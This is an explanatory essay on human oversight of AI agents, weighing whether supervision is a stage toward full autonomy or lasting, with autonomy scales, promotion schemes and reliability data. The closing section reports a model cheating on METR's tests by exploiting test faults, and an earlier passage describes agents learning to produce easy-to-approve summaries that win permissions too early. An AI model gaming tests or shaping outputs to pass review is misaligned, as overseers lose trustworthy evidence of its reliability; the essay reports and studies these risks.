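# Human Oversight of AI Agents: A Stage on the Way to Full Autonomy, or a Lasting Arrangement

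## What human oversight of an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps toward a goal. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can search a database, fill in a form, send a payment and then check that the payment arrived. Most organisations that use agents have people approve, watch or correct the work, an arrangement known as supervised deployment. People disagree about whether this arrangement is temporary. On the stepping-stone view, supervised deployment is a stage that leads to full autonomy, in which no person approves or watches individual actions, though people may still set the rules and audit the results. On the lasting-arrangement view, human supervision will or should remain, however capable agents become.

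Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the field has no widely accepted definition of "agent" and that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Both definitions include some independence, which complicates a discussion of supervision. Here, a system that uses tools to take steps toward a goal counts as an agent, even if it stops to ask before every step.

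### One refund agent, four arrangements

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the returns policy, works out the amount, issues the refund through the payment system and replies to the customer. The shop's staff can oversee this agent in quite different ways.

When a person must approve each action, the agent prepares a $40 refund and stops. No money moves until an employee reads the case and approves the refund.

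Under live monitoring, the agent makes payments on its own while a supervisor watches the open cases on a screen and can halt a payment or take over a conversation. Salesforce sells a similar product for customer service. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) reports that supervisors using it see live transcripts and customer-sentiment flags, and transfer a chat to a human colleague when they judge it necessary. The monitoring setup has no automatic hand-over, so a human steps in only if the supervisor notices a problem.

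One form of oversight is reviewing an agent's work after it is finished. For example, nobody watches the agent during the week, and on Friday an employee reads what it did. If it sent a mistaken refund on Tuesday, she is too late to stop it, but she can change the agent's instructions to prevent the same mistake the following week. Tutors in the study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) did similar work when they read records of past conversations between students and an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers.

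The last arrangement is rules with audits only, where the owner sets limits in advance (no refund above $200 or without an order number) and an accountant checks the totals every quarter. This is full autonomy because no person approves or watches individual refunds, even though a person wrote every rule.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most oversight of AI agents puts a human either in the loop or on the loop. A human in the loop must approve or supply something before the agent's action takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the agent act by itself and can step in. An intervention is any act of stopping, correcting or taking over from the system.

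Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two kinds of oversight by cause and effect. They suggest asking whether the process would still produce anything without the person. Without the employee who approves refunds, no customer would get one. The supervisor at the monitoring screen can redirect the process, but refunds would go through without him. This test settles some cases that the spatial metaphor of the loop leaves unclear. A person whose signature is compulsory is in the loop, however routine the signing has become. If the shop holds each day's refunds until someone has read through the batch in the evening, Baum and Laux count that as live oversight with a delay, because the reader can still stop a payment before it takes effect.

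They use "on the loop" more broadly than most people do. Their usage covers live watching, later review, and rules set in advance, as long as people keep inspecting the results and revising the rules. By that definition, even the shop with only limits and a quarterly audit has a human on the loop. The narrower and more common definition requires that someone be able to step in while the agent acts. By that definition, the shop has no human on the loop, and the Friday reader is closer to an auditor. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether humans will "stay on the loop" arises because writers define the term differently.

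People can oversee a single agent from several positions at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering these positions by stakes, with a person in the loop only above a certain value or where the case involves vulnerable people, a person on the loop for general monitoring, and people "over the loop" who set objectives and review performance in aggregate. The shop might require approval for refunds above $100 and monitor those below it. Approval gives the strongest control, but it is slow and becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Aggregate review scales well but catches harm to an individual customer late. The paper also describes approving each action of an agent on a long task as "impossible by construction". That seems too strong for a refund agent, which takes perhaps six steps per case, but about right for an agent that takes thousands.

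The point at which a person steps in also determines which errors they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the points at which a person might do so: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity, intervening during execution, inspecting the result, and investigating an incident. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. For example, an employee who approves the plan "refund the broken kettle" does not see the agent type 400 instead of 40 into the payment tool.

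Giving a person a place in the process does not guarantee oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a cycle in which people monitor the work, assess the risks against some goal, decide what to do, and then intervene or leave things alone. An employee who clicks "approve" three hundred times an hour without reading is in the loop but does none of this. Baum and Laux go further and reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared for the job and able to reduce the risk substantially. By their definition, these people are on the loop, because a person whose click the process needs is acting as part of it. One employee can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux consider that a design problem.

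Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term more broadly, for any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. This is the ordinary sense, and it includes approval. They also explain that "human in the loop" carries so many expectations because it comes from several fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning to supply labels and feedback for training. The shop's employee may fill all three roles with one click, because she blocks a bad payment or authorises a good one, and the developer may use her decision to train the next version of the agent. Often she is also the user, with a queue of customers to clear, so she has a reason to hurry the work she has to check.

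### Levels of autonomy

Scales that rank machines by how much they do without a person go back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. In a version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats this change from requiring approval to allowing a veto as just another step.

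Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out a widely used five-level scale of autonomy for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on how good the agent is, they run the same request through all five with the same model, tools and computer. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

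1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request or completes a line of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the work and comes back to the user for preferences and direction. The user can comment and ask for changes but may have no way to take the controls.
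4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login page, or when it reaches an action that needs a sign-off.
5. **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

A refund agent that pays small claims and stops for anything above $100 is at level 4. The scale defines the "user" as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent, so an approver at level 4 need not be a person. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale for public offices and changes the top level, describing level 5 as automated checks with a supervisor who reviews flagged exceptions and can intervene. That supervisor is on the loop, whereas the observer in the original scale can only shut the agent down.

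Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very able agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this into a procedure for ExxonMobil, where they work. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature first. They grade what an agent can do on one five-step scale and what the company allows it to do on another. The agent's capability grade determines the highest permission it can receive. Reviewers then consider the possible impact, whether the company can undo the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level,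 the company should not deploy the agent in that form.

The permission levels are informally called "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At "eyes on" the agent acts, but either a person approves the action or the company can reverse it or limit the damage. At "mind on" people set goals and limits beforehand and no longer supervise the steps. At "mind off" they set only policies. A coding agent that saves its changes to version control might qualify for "eyes on", since a programmer can restore the earlier version, but commands sent to a chemical plant cannot be undone this way. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels. They are engineers in an industry where many actions are irreversible, and a shop that uses an agent to refund small purchases might reasonably choose a higher level.

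An autonomy level also can't capture every difference in what an agent is permitted to do. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, in which the agent stops because its confidence is low or the case falls outside its remit. "Ask above $100" is a checkpoint, while "ask when unsure" is an escalation and protects the shop only to the extent that the agent recognizes when it should be unsure. They also distinguish an agent's autonomy from what its tools let it do. An agent that can only draft refunds can safely run with less supervision than one that can pay them.

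Driving has the best-known scale, and the comparison with agents relies on it heavily. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out six levels. The duties in the table follow SAE's summary chart for the public (2021) and *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | What the person must do |
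|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person; features only warn or help for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person, with help on steering or speed | Supervise constantly |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The person, with help on steering and speed | Supervise constantly |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The feature, under limited conditions | Drive when the feature asks |
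| 4 | High Driving Automation | The feature, under limited conditions | Nothing for safety; perhaps drive to places the feature does not cover |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The feature, under all conditions | Nothing |

The SAE levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can move between them on a single trip. They also describe the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. SAE still considers someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running to be the driver.

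Level 4 means different things for cars and agents. A level 4 car is fully autonomous within set limits, such as one district in good weather, while a level 4 agent on the scale of Feng and colleagues still waits for human approval. Zheng and colleagues also object that analogies to driving levels often combine what a system can do and what it is allowed to do in a single scale. On such a scale, every gain in ability looks like a reason to remove the human.

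### Three questions under one heading

Whether human oversight is a stage or a permanent feature involves three questions. The first is a prediction about whether oversight will last. The second is a causal question about whether it speeds up or slows down the move to full autonomy. The third is whether it should last, which is a question of values that no forecast can answer.

In the interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, spoke of building up confidence in a system and then seeing "how we can incrementally release the human". These are expectations from a small group, and they mostly still involve a person watching the system. The interviews also include a defence case in which national law requires human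 responsibility for lethal decisions, and a better system would not remove that requirement unless the law changed.

Human supervision could either speed up or delay full autonomy. Supervised work produces a record of performance and a stock of corrections, and both could help a developer remove the supervisor sooner. But supervision could also make a half-reliable agent good enough to sell, which would weaken the developer's reason to make it reliable enough to work unsupervised. Feng and colleagues think the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as when the material is so complex that a user's intervention would add errors.

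A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone may predict that the shop will drop approvals within two years, because wages cost more than the occasional wrong refund, and think this a mistake. Someone else may believe that supervision is the fastest way to reach autonomy, and oppose or favour it for that reason. Evidence that employees approve refunds without reading them weakens the case for relying on approval today. It also suggests that the shop would lose less by dropping approval, so it may support a forecast that supervision will end, but it doesn't show that customers would be better off.

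"Lasting" is also ambiguous. It may mean that people keep approving or watching individual actions, or only that they keep authority over the rules. Even at "mind off", the highest permission level that Zheng and colleagues describe, people define the policies and the organisation remains accountable for the results. If an agent runs a shop at that level, it has full autonomy, but the shop's owner is still in charge. Defenders of the stepping-stone view and of the lasting-arrangement view could both cite the shop as proof. They would still disagree about whether someone should review a refund before it is paid, and about whether the owner could take the work back after her staff had gone years without doing it.

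## The argument that oversight is a stage on the way to full autonomy

Many people in the industry treat human oversight of agents as provisional. In March 2025, the Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* collected technology companies' assurances that people would always be in the loop, and suggested that this promise might be temporary. The fullest defence of provisional oversight is *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), by two people at Stanford University and one at Inquiryon, a California company.

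### Four stages

Cheng and colleagues describe a path that agents should travel in order. The refund agent from the previous section would go through it like this:

1. Assisted agents only recommend. The agent suggests a $40 refund, and the employee decides and pays it.
2. Collaborative agents share the decisions and the work. The agent prepares the refund, and the employee adds what it can't know, such as a promise that a colleague made by phone.
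3. Under supervised autonomy, the agent works alone within narrow limits, and people review what it does.
4. Under full autonomy with human governance, the agent works alone within rules that people write and can audit.

Cheng and colleagues argue that an agent should move to the next stage only when its record justifies it, because trust has to come from performance people have observed, not from a designer's declaration. They argue that oversight also helps the agent improve, because people catch errors caused by invented facts, biased data or missing context, and developers can learn from those corrections. They therefore object to calling oversight an administrative overhead. They also warn that a company that skips stages may deploy an agent before it is ready, and that the resulting loss of confidence could set back innovation and adoption.

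They compare agents to cars. In their account, driver assistance came first, then features that let the driver briefly stop steering, and public trust grew with each step (some developers of driverless cars took a different route). They expect agents to mature faster than cars did because software gets feedback more quickly, the physical risks are lower and AI research is accelerating.

Those reasons are plausible for a refund agent but weaker for some other tasks on Cheng and colleagues' list, such as filing drug prescriptions and guiding robots. Quick feedback also depends on somebody noticing the error. It is obvious when a car hits a wall, but a customer who receives $10 too much may never mention it.

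### From "full" to "governed" autonomy

In October 2026, Cheng, Cheng and Siu published a revised version of the scheme in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. It omits the earlier prediction that agents will outpace cars. The first three stages are the same, but the last is now "governed autonomy", and the paper says its purpose is to regulate human involvement rather than eliminate it.

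The new paper also gives examples of rules for such an agent, which would have to refer high-value payments to a person and get approval before emailing anyone outside a trusted list or rewriting a code repository's history. Some rules are fixed, but a language model helps to judge ambiguous cases, so software partly determines when a person hears about a problem. The organisation can still roll back an agent's autonomy.

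An agent that stops for approval before a large payment has a human in the loop for that payment. So the last stage of the October scheme can include actions that are not fully autonomous, which brings it closer to the view that oversight is a lasting arrangement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated the framework in production.

### Moving up, and moving back

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached a similar position after a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. Since nobody can approve every action in a long chain, they recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive or reversible an action is. They would let organisations relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable, and they say developers should base an agent's autonomy on data about its actual performance instead of fixing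 it in advance. This principle is looser than the four-stage path, since an organisation could follow it for decades without ever eliminating approvals.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) sets out a stricter version for self-driving laboratories, where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. At level 1 a person approves each step, and at level 2 a person watches continuously. At level 3 the system works alone within strict limits while someone stands by, and at level 4 people only check periodically. To move from level 2 to level 3, a system needs an incident-free record of "typically hundreds of successful operations". If it then causes a safety incident or breaks one of its limits, it automatically drops back to a lower level, and it can't advance again until staff have found the cause and verified the fix. Level 5, with no human involvement, is presented only as a theoretical endpoint,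 out of reach with present AI systems and regulations.

The laboratory scheme also includes a technique that doesn't fit a path to autonomy through human supervision. It makes materials by heating them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a person watching to react, so the protection has to come from physical limits and automatic controls from the start.

Several schemes for software agents can also return an agent to a lower level of autonomy. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, deliberately makes promotion slow and demotion fast. Any team member can demote an agent without formal approval, and the team must demote it if they no longer have enough capacity to check its work. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which deals with agents that repair computer networks, a pattern of human overrides triggers a review and possibly a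 demotion. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, gives a good reason for such rules. An agent may earn its permission with one underlying model, then make more errors after a developer upgrades to a new one.

Demotion makes the stepping-stone view more cautious, but it also creates a burden that these schemes mostly leave out. If the refund agent goes back to needing approval, someone who still knows how to judge a refund has to be available. A shop that wants to be able to reverse its decision must therefore keep some supervisors practiced at judging refunds, even during the years when it doesn't need them to.

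### How reliable is reliable enough

Cheng and colleagues insist that any reduction in oversight must rest on "measurable improvements, not assumption". But they didn't name a measure or a number in January, and in October they left the thresholds to each organisation's policy. This is reasonable up to a point, because a kettle refund and a drug prescription shouldn't have the same threshold. But it means that managers can keep approvals forever or drop them next week and still say they are following the scheme. Without set thresholds, the argument also doesn't predict whether or when supervision will end.

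*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) sets numerical requirements for promotion and names its levels after jobs. An "intern" agent only reads and reports, a "junior" needs approval for every action, a "senior" acts and then notifies people, and a "principal" works alone within its field. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an intern, four as a junior and eight as a senior. It needs more than 95% accuracy to become a senior and more than 99% to become a principal, with no critical incidents, and several people must sign off. The framework lists limited customer refunds as work for a senior agent, so the shop's agent could be refunding customers without prior approval after six weeks and could reach the top level after fourteen.

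The numbers are less reliable than they look, because a junior agent's 95% is the share of its recommendations that people accept. An employee who accepted every recommendation without reading it would give the agent a score of 100%. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue as one of the main risks for agents at this level.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) deals with this problem more openly. Its rule applies to each skill separately, so an agent might handle refunds alone while people still approve its replies to angry customers. The rule uses the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a fixed-size window that a person had to correct. For promotion, the rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality automatically, enough outputs must pass that as well. A person must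 authorise any promotion, but demotion is automatic.

Suppose the shop uses windows of 100 refunds and sets the limit at 2%. The employee corrected six refunds three windows ago and one in the latest window, so the agent qualifies on corrections. But it would also qualify if she had stopped checking. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. A smaller problem is that the rule, taken literally, would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the beginning, because a rate of zero can't fall.

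Cheng and Cheng (2026) suggest in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation might safely automate them, and that frequent overrides point to a need for tighter limits. The same ambiguity affects this suggestion, because repeated approval is useful evidence only if the approvals involved some thought. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) builds this condition into its scale. To earn the middle level, a deployment needs a log showing that people's approvals were substantive, not just software that asks for approval.

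A deeper objection to relying on an agent's record is that it may not show how the agent will handle new situations. Mitchell and colleagues argue that because developers build agents to be flexible, nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail. If so, a shop can learn rather little from a thousand good refunds for broken kettles about how its agent will treat the first customer who asks for a refund on behalf of a dead relative. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight obsolete. They consider this an undemonstrated assumption about future progress, and they think some failures are unavoidable in systems that serve users with conflicting needs. The objection is strongest for general-purpose agents. An agent that can only issue refunds below $100 can fail in fewer unexpected ways, and its record covers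 more of the situations it will face.

### What people still do at the top

In most of these schemes, people have something left to do when the agent reaches the highest level.

| Scheme | Highest level | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, January 2026 | Full autonomy with human governance | Set policy, audit and make spot checks |
| Cheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Governed autonomy | Set policy and authorise some high-risk actions |
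| Cloud Security Alliance | Principal | Oversee strategy and handle the unusual cases that the agent passes on |
| *Soei* | Unattended delivery | Set policy and review audits |
| *Safe-SDL* | Full autonomy | Nothing, but the level is only theoretical |

People give up supervising most individual steps but keep control of the rules, much as they do at the top of Zheng and colleagues' permission scale. Many defenders of lasting oversight would accept this arrangement for small refunds, and the October version of the stepping-stone view accepts human approval for large payments. The two views then differ mainly over which actions need approval, and the answer can change. A shop might treat approval as a stage for $40 refunds and drop it this year, but keep it indefinitely for $5,000 refunds.

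The two sides still disagree about the $5,000 refund. Supporters of the stepping-stone view think a good enough record would eventually justify removing the approval requirement, while supporters of the lasting-arrangement view may think no record would, because the customer is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it.

Some of the evidence that Cheng and colleagues cite for their path fits the lasting-arrangement view at least as well. They refer to experiments in which an augmented-reality assistant guided people through cooking and battlefield medicine. People did better with the assistant, and also did better afterwards without it. This is a good result for collaboration, but because the learner was the human, it doesn't show that an agent becomes safe to leave alone after working alongside people. If a person and an agent together outperform either one alone, that is a reason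 to keep them working together.

### How supervision might speed up or slow down autonomy

Whether supervision brings full autonomy closer depends on the alternative. Cheng and colleagues compare it with releasing unsupervised agents too early. A developer could also keep an agent out of real use until it can work alone, and supervised deployment might lead to full autonomy faster or slower than that approach. Supervision may also help an agent become able to work alone sooner without it being allowed to do so sooner, or the reverse.

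There are four main ways in which supervision might speed things up:

- A visible record of good work may build trust, so that managers and customers allow the agent to do more. The Cloud Security Alliance expects this and calls oversight "an accelerator rather than a bottleneck".
- Approvals and corrections may become training data, which would help agents to stop making the errors that supervisors were there to catch.
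- Human review may let companies sell agents that can't yet work alone, and the revenue may pay for better ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits review with helping AI coding assistants to spread widely despite their imperfect reliability.
- Regulators may give legal permission for supervised use first and extend it if the results are good. This can't happen where the law requires a human decision whatever the evidence, as in the defence project described in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*.

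Supervision might also slow things down:

- Reviewers cost money. If their wages use up most of the savings, organisations may deploy fewer agents and gather less evidence about them, although the same wages give them a motive to remove the reviewers.
- Waiting for approval creates friction. Cheng and Cheng note that continuous intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation, and companies may respond by giving agents only short tasks, which would leave no record for long ones.
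- Supervisors who rarely see an error may become complacent. If they then miss a serious one, the accident could cost agents the permissions they already have.
- People whose jobs consist of oversight have a reason to defend it. The research head of the freelance platform Upwork told Axios that the ability to provide oversight is a skill workers will need in future, and the more people build careers on it, the more resistance its removal may meet.

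Complacency could also work in the other direction. When reviewers approve without reading, the agent's record looks clean, and it may gain permission that its reliability doesn't justify. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train on such approvals, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Agents would then gain permission too early, while their actual reliability stayed the same or got worse.

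## How far agents are from working without supervision

Before a shop owner stops checking a refund agent's work, the owner needs to know whether the agent can finish the work, get the same kind of case right every time, and stay within its instructions when a case goes badly. Agents are improving at all three, but at different speeds, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

### Finished work

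Freelance projects directly test whether an agent can do a whole job, because clients have already paid people to do them. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave agents such projects. For the best agent as of October 2025, evaluators judged the work to be at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 21.3% for the company's Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous Fable model. The top score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, and more than half of that gain came with one release.

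The scoring is all or nothing, so a nearly finished project counts the same as an unusable one. The index therefore shows how often an agent's work is acceptable without fixes, but it is a poor guide to how much the agent helps someone willing to make them. A client who accepted everything from Fable 5.2 without checking it would get substandard work on almost six projects in ten. But the score doesn't show that anyone must watch the agent while it works. A client could inspect only the result, like the employee who reads the refund log on Friday.

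The average also covers many kinds of project, and an organisation can choose the ones that suit its agent. But results on more ordinary office work aren't much higher. In Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, at 53.9%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

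Agents have improved fastest on work that software can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an update on their abilities in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that progress has become harder to measure. They had added longer, more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason, according to the article, is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is difficult when success is ill-defined or takes a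 long time to confirm.

When an agent handles a refund, software can confirm that $40 reached the right card, but it can't easily check whether the agent was right to believe the customer or whether a small goodwill payment would have kept her business.

### The same task, many times

An agent that handles one refund correctly may mishandle a similar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill.

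Kelly and colleagues put every question to every model six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which means 16 answers without a mistake. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five could answer at least one question in every family, so they rarely lacked the skill altogether.

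Small gaps between models on a single try grew large over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen tries had to be right.

A model can fall short by getting a question wrong every time or only sometimes. Across the 18 models, each kind of failure accounted for about half of the shortfall. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were mostly on questions it got wrong every time. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its errors had been scattered at random, the second figure would have been only about 70% (0.978 to the power of 16).

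This matters for supervision because consistent errors are much easier to manage. If the refund agent always misreads handwritten receipts, the shop can discover this by testing and send those receipts to an employee. If it misreads one receipt in fifty for no visible reason, the shop must either check all of them or accept the loss. Failure on one question also only weakly predicted failure on its variants, so finding one error may not help the shop find others.

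The percentages understate how well models do everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. They also tested single answers without tools, whereas an agent takes many steps and can sometimes check them. A refund agent that reads typed messages should therefore do better than these figures suggest, though this may not hold if it has to judge photographs of broken kettles.

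A single person answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three out of four people solved. The best models scored higher than this in a single try on the full set. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but they were good at counting objects and reading text in images, which models often got wrong. That supports keeping a person alongside an agent for some tasks even when the person is less accurate overall.

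*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* divides reliability into four parts, drawn from safety-critical engineering: consistency, robustness (whether a system copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). A refund agent that is consistent in ordinary weeks could still go wrong when the shop changes its returns policy. A rule such as "ask when unsure" works only if the agent is predictable in this sense. The paper warns that more capable agents aren't automatically more reliable, so developers need to measure capability and reliability separately.

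### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

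In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours and 30 minutes at 50% success, but only about 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%. These numbers are approximate, partly because METR corrected an error in its calculations the following month. Newer models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

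The difference between 14 hours and one hour shows how much the required success rate matters. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, just as the number of radioactive atoms in a sample falls over time. If *t* is the length of the task and *T*50 is the 50% horizon, then:

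success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*50)

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* suggests why agents might fail more often at longer tasks. A task may be a chain of steps in which a failure at any step can end the attempt, so doubling the number of steps doubles the chances to fail.

Solving the formula for *t* gives a horizon of *T*50 × log₂(1/*p*) at any success rate *p*. The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 14 hours and 30 minutes.

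| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 13 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 75 seconds |

Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person a long day should work unsupervised only on tasks that take a person up to 13 minutes, if its owner will tolerate one failure in a hundred. On refunds that take an employee five minutes, the agent would fail about once in 250 cases.

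The model can also be used to estimate roughly how long reliability might take. Newsroom America reports that METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months. Multiplying a horizon by 69 takes about six doublings, so at that rate an agent would become 99% reliable at a given length of task about two years after it reached 50%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take about another thirteen months. These estimates assume that the trend continues and that the model is right, but the evidence contradicts the model in one important respect.

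For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 4 hours and 40 minutes, more than four times METR's estimate. Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the chance of failure per minute probably falls as a task continues. Agents therefore do better than his model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter tasks, which people are most likely to leave to an agent unsupervised.

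The correction comes from a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, which adds a second parameter, κ, to the formula:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*T*50)^κ)

When κ is 1, the model is the same as Ord's original. When κ is lower, the agent fails more on short tasks and less on long ones. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, puts Hamilton's estimates at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. With κ at 0.6, the agent in the table would fail about 5% of 13-minute tasks instead of 1%, and its 99% horizon would fall to 45 seconds.

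METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Proving a very low failure rate takes a great deal of evidence, so METR would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the others, but its current length is unknown. An owner deciding whether to stop checking refunds needs that figure most.

The falling failure rate has at least two possible causes. The agent might recover from its early mistakes. Or some tasks might suit the agent and others might not, in which case it would fail the unsuitable ones early, and the average failure rate would fall with length even if it never repaired a mistake. METR's data suggest that differences between tasks explain at least part of the fall. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always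 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore partly reflects a mixture of tasks that need no supervision and tasks that the agent shouldn't attempt.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with what METR's trend would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are too long by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The predictions are extrapolations, since METR hasn't measured those models directly, but it is hard to attribute errors that large to the method alone.

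### Conduct when a task goes badly

An agent can also fail by doing something its owner would not have allowed. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task ruled out. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. A customer who saw only the results might have thought the model was doing excellent work.

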